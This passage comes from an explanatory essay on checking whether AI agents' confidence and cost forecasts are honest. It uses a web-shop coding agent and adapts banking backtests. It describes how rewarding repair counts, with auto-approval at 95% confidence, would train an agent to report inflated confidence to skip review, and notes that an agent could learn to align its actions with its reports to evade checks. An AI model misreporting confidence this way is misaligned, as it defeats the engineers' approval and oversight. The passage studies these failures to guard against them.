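In most of the experiments on predicted success, the models were overconfident even though nothing depended on their estimates. Owners could easily give an agent an incentive to overstate its confidence as well. Suppose the web shop lets an agent install patches without approval whenever it reports at least 95% confidence, and later trains it with rewards for the number of repairs it completes. The training would then reward the agent for reporting 95% whether or not it was that confident. Training that rewards honest confidence could counteract this, but the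 shop would also have to stop rewarding the number of repairs.

The German loans suggest another check, comparing an agent's reports with its actions. If the coding agent reports 95% confidence in a patch but sets aside most of its budget for fixing that patch later, the engineer should ask why. The check works only if the agent hasn't learned to make its actions match its reports.

The engineer could also adapt the trading test to costs. Before each repair, the agent would forecast an amount that its spending should exceed on only one repair in a hundred. Over the last 250 repairs, the engineer would count a failure whenever the agent spent more than its forecast or gave none. After five failures, the engineer could add a margin to the agent's forecasts, and after ten, stop using them. An agent that exceeded its forecasts on one repair in five would reach ten failures after about 50 repairs.

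Changing the model or harness would make the old record less reliable, and several failures might have a single cause, such as a new payment system. The count also ignores the size of each failure, so a repair that costs $5,000 more than forecast counts the same as one that costs $5 more. In 1996 the Basel Committee told regulators to worry more about losses far above the forecast, and the engineer should do the same.
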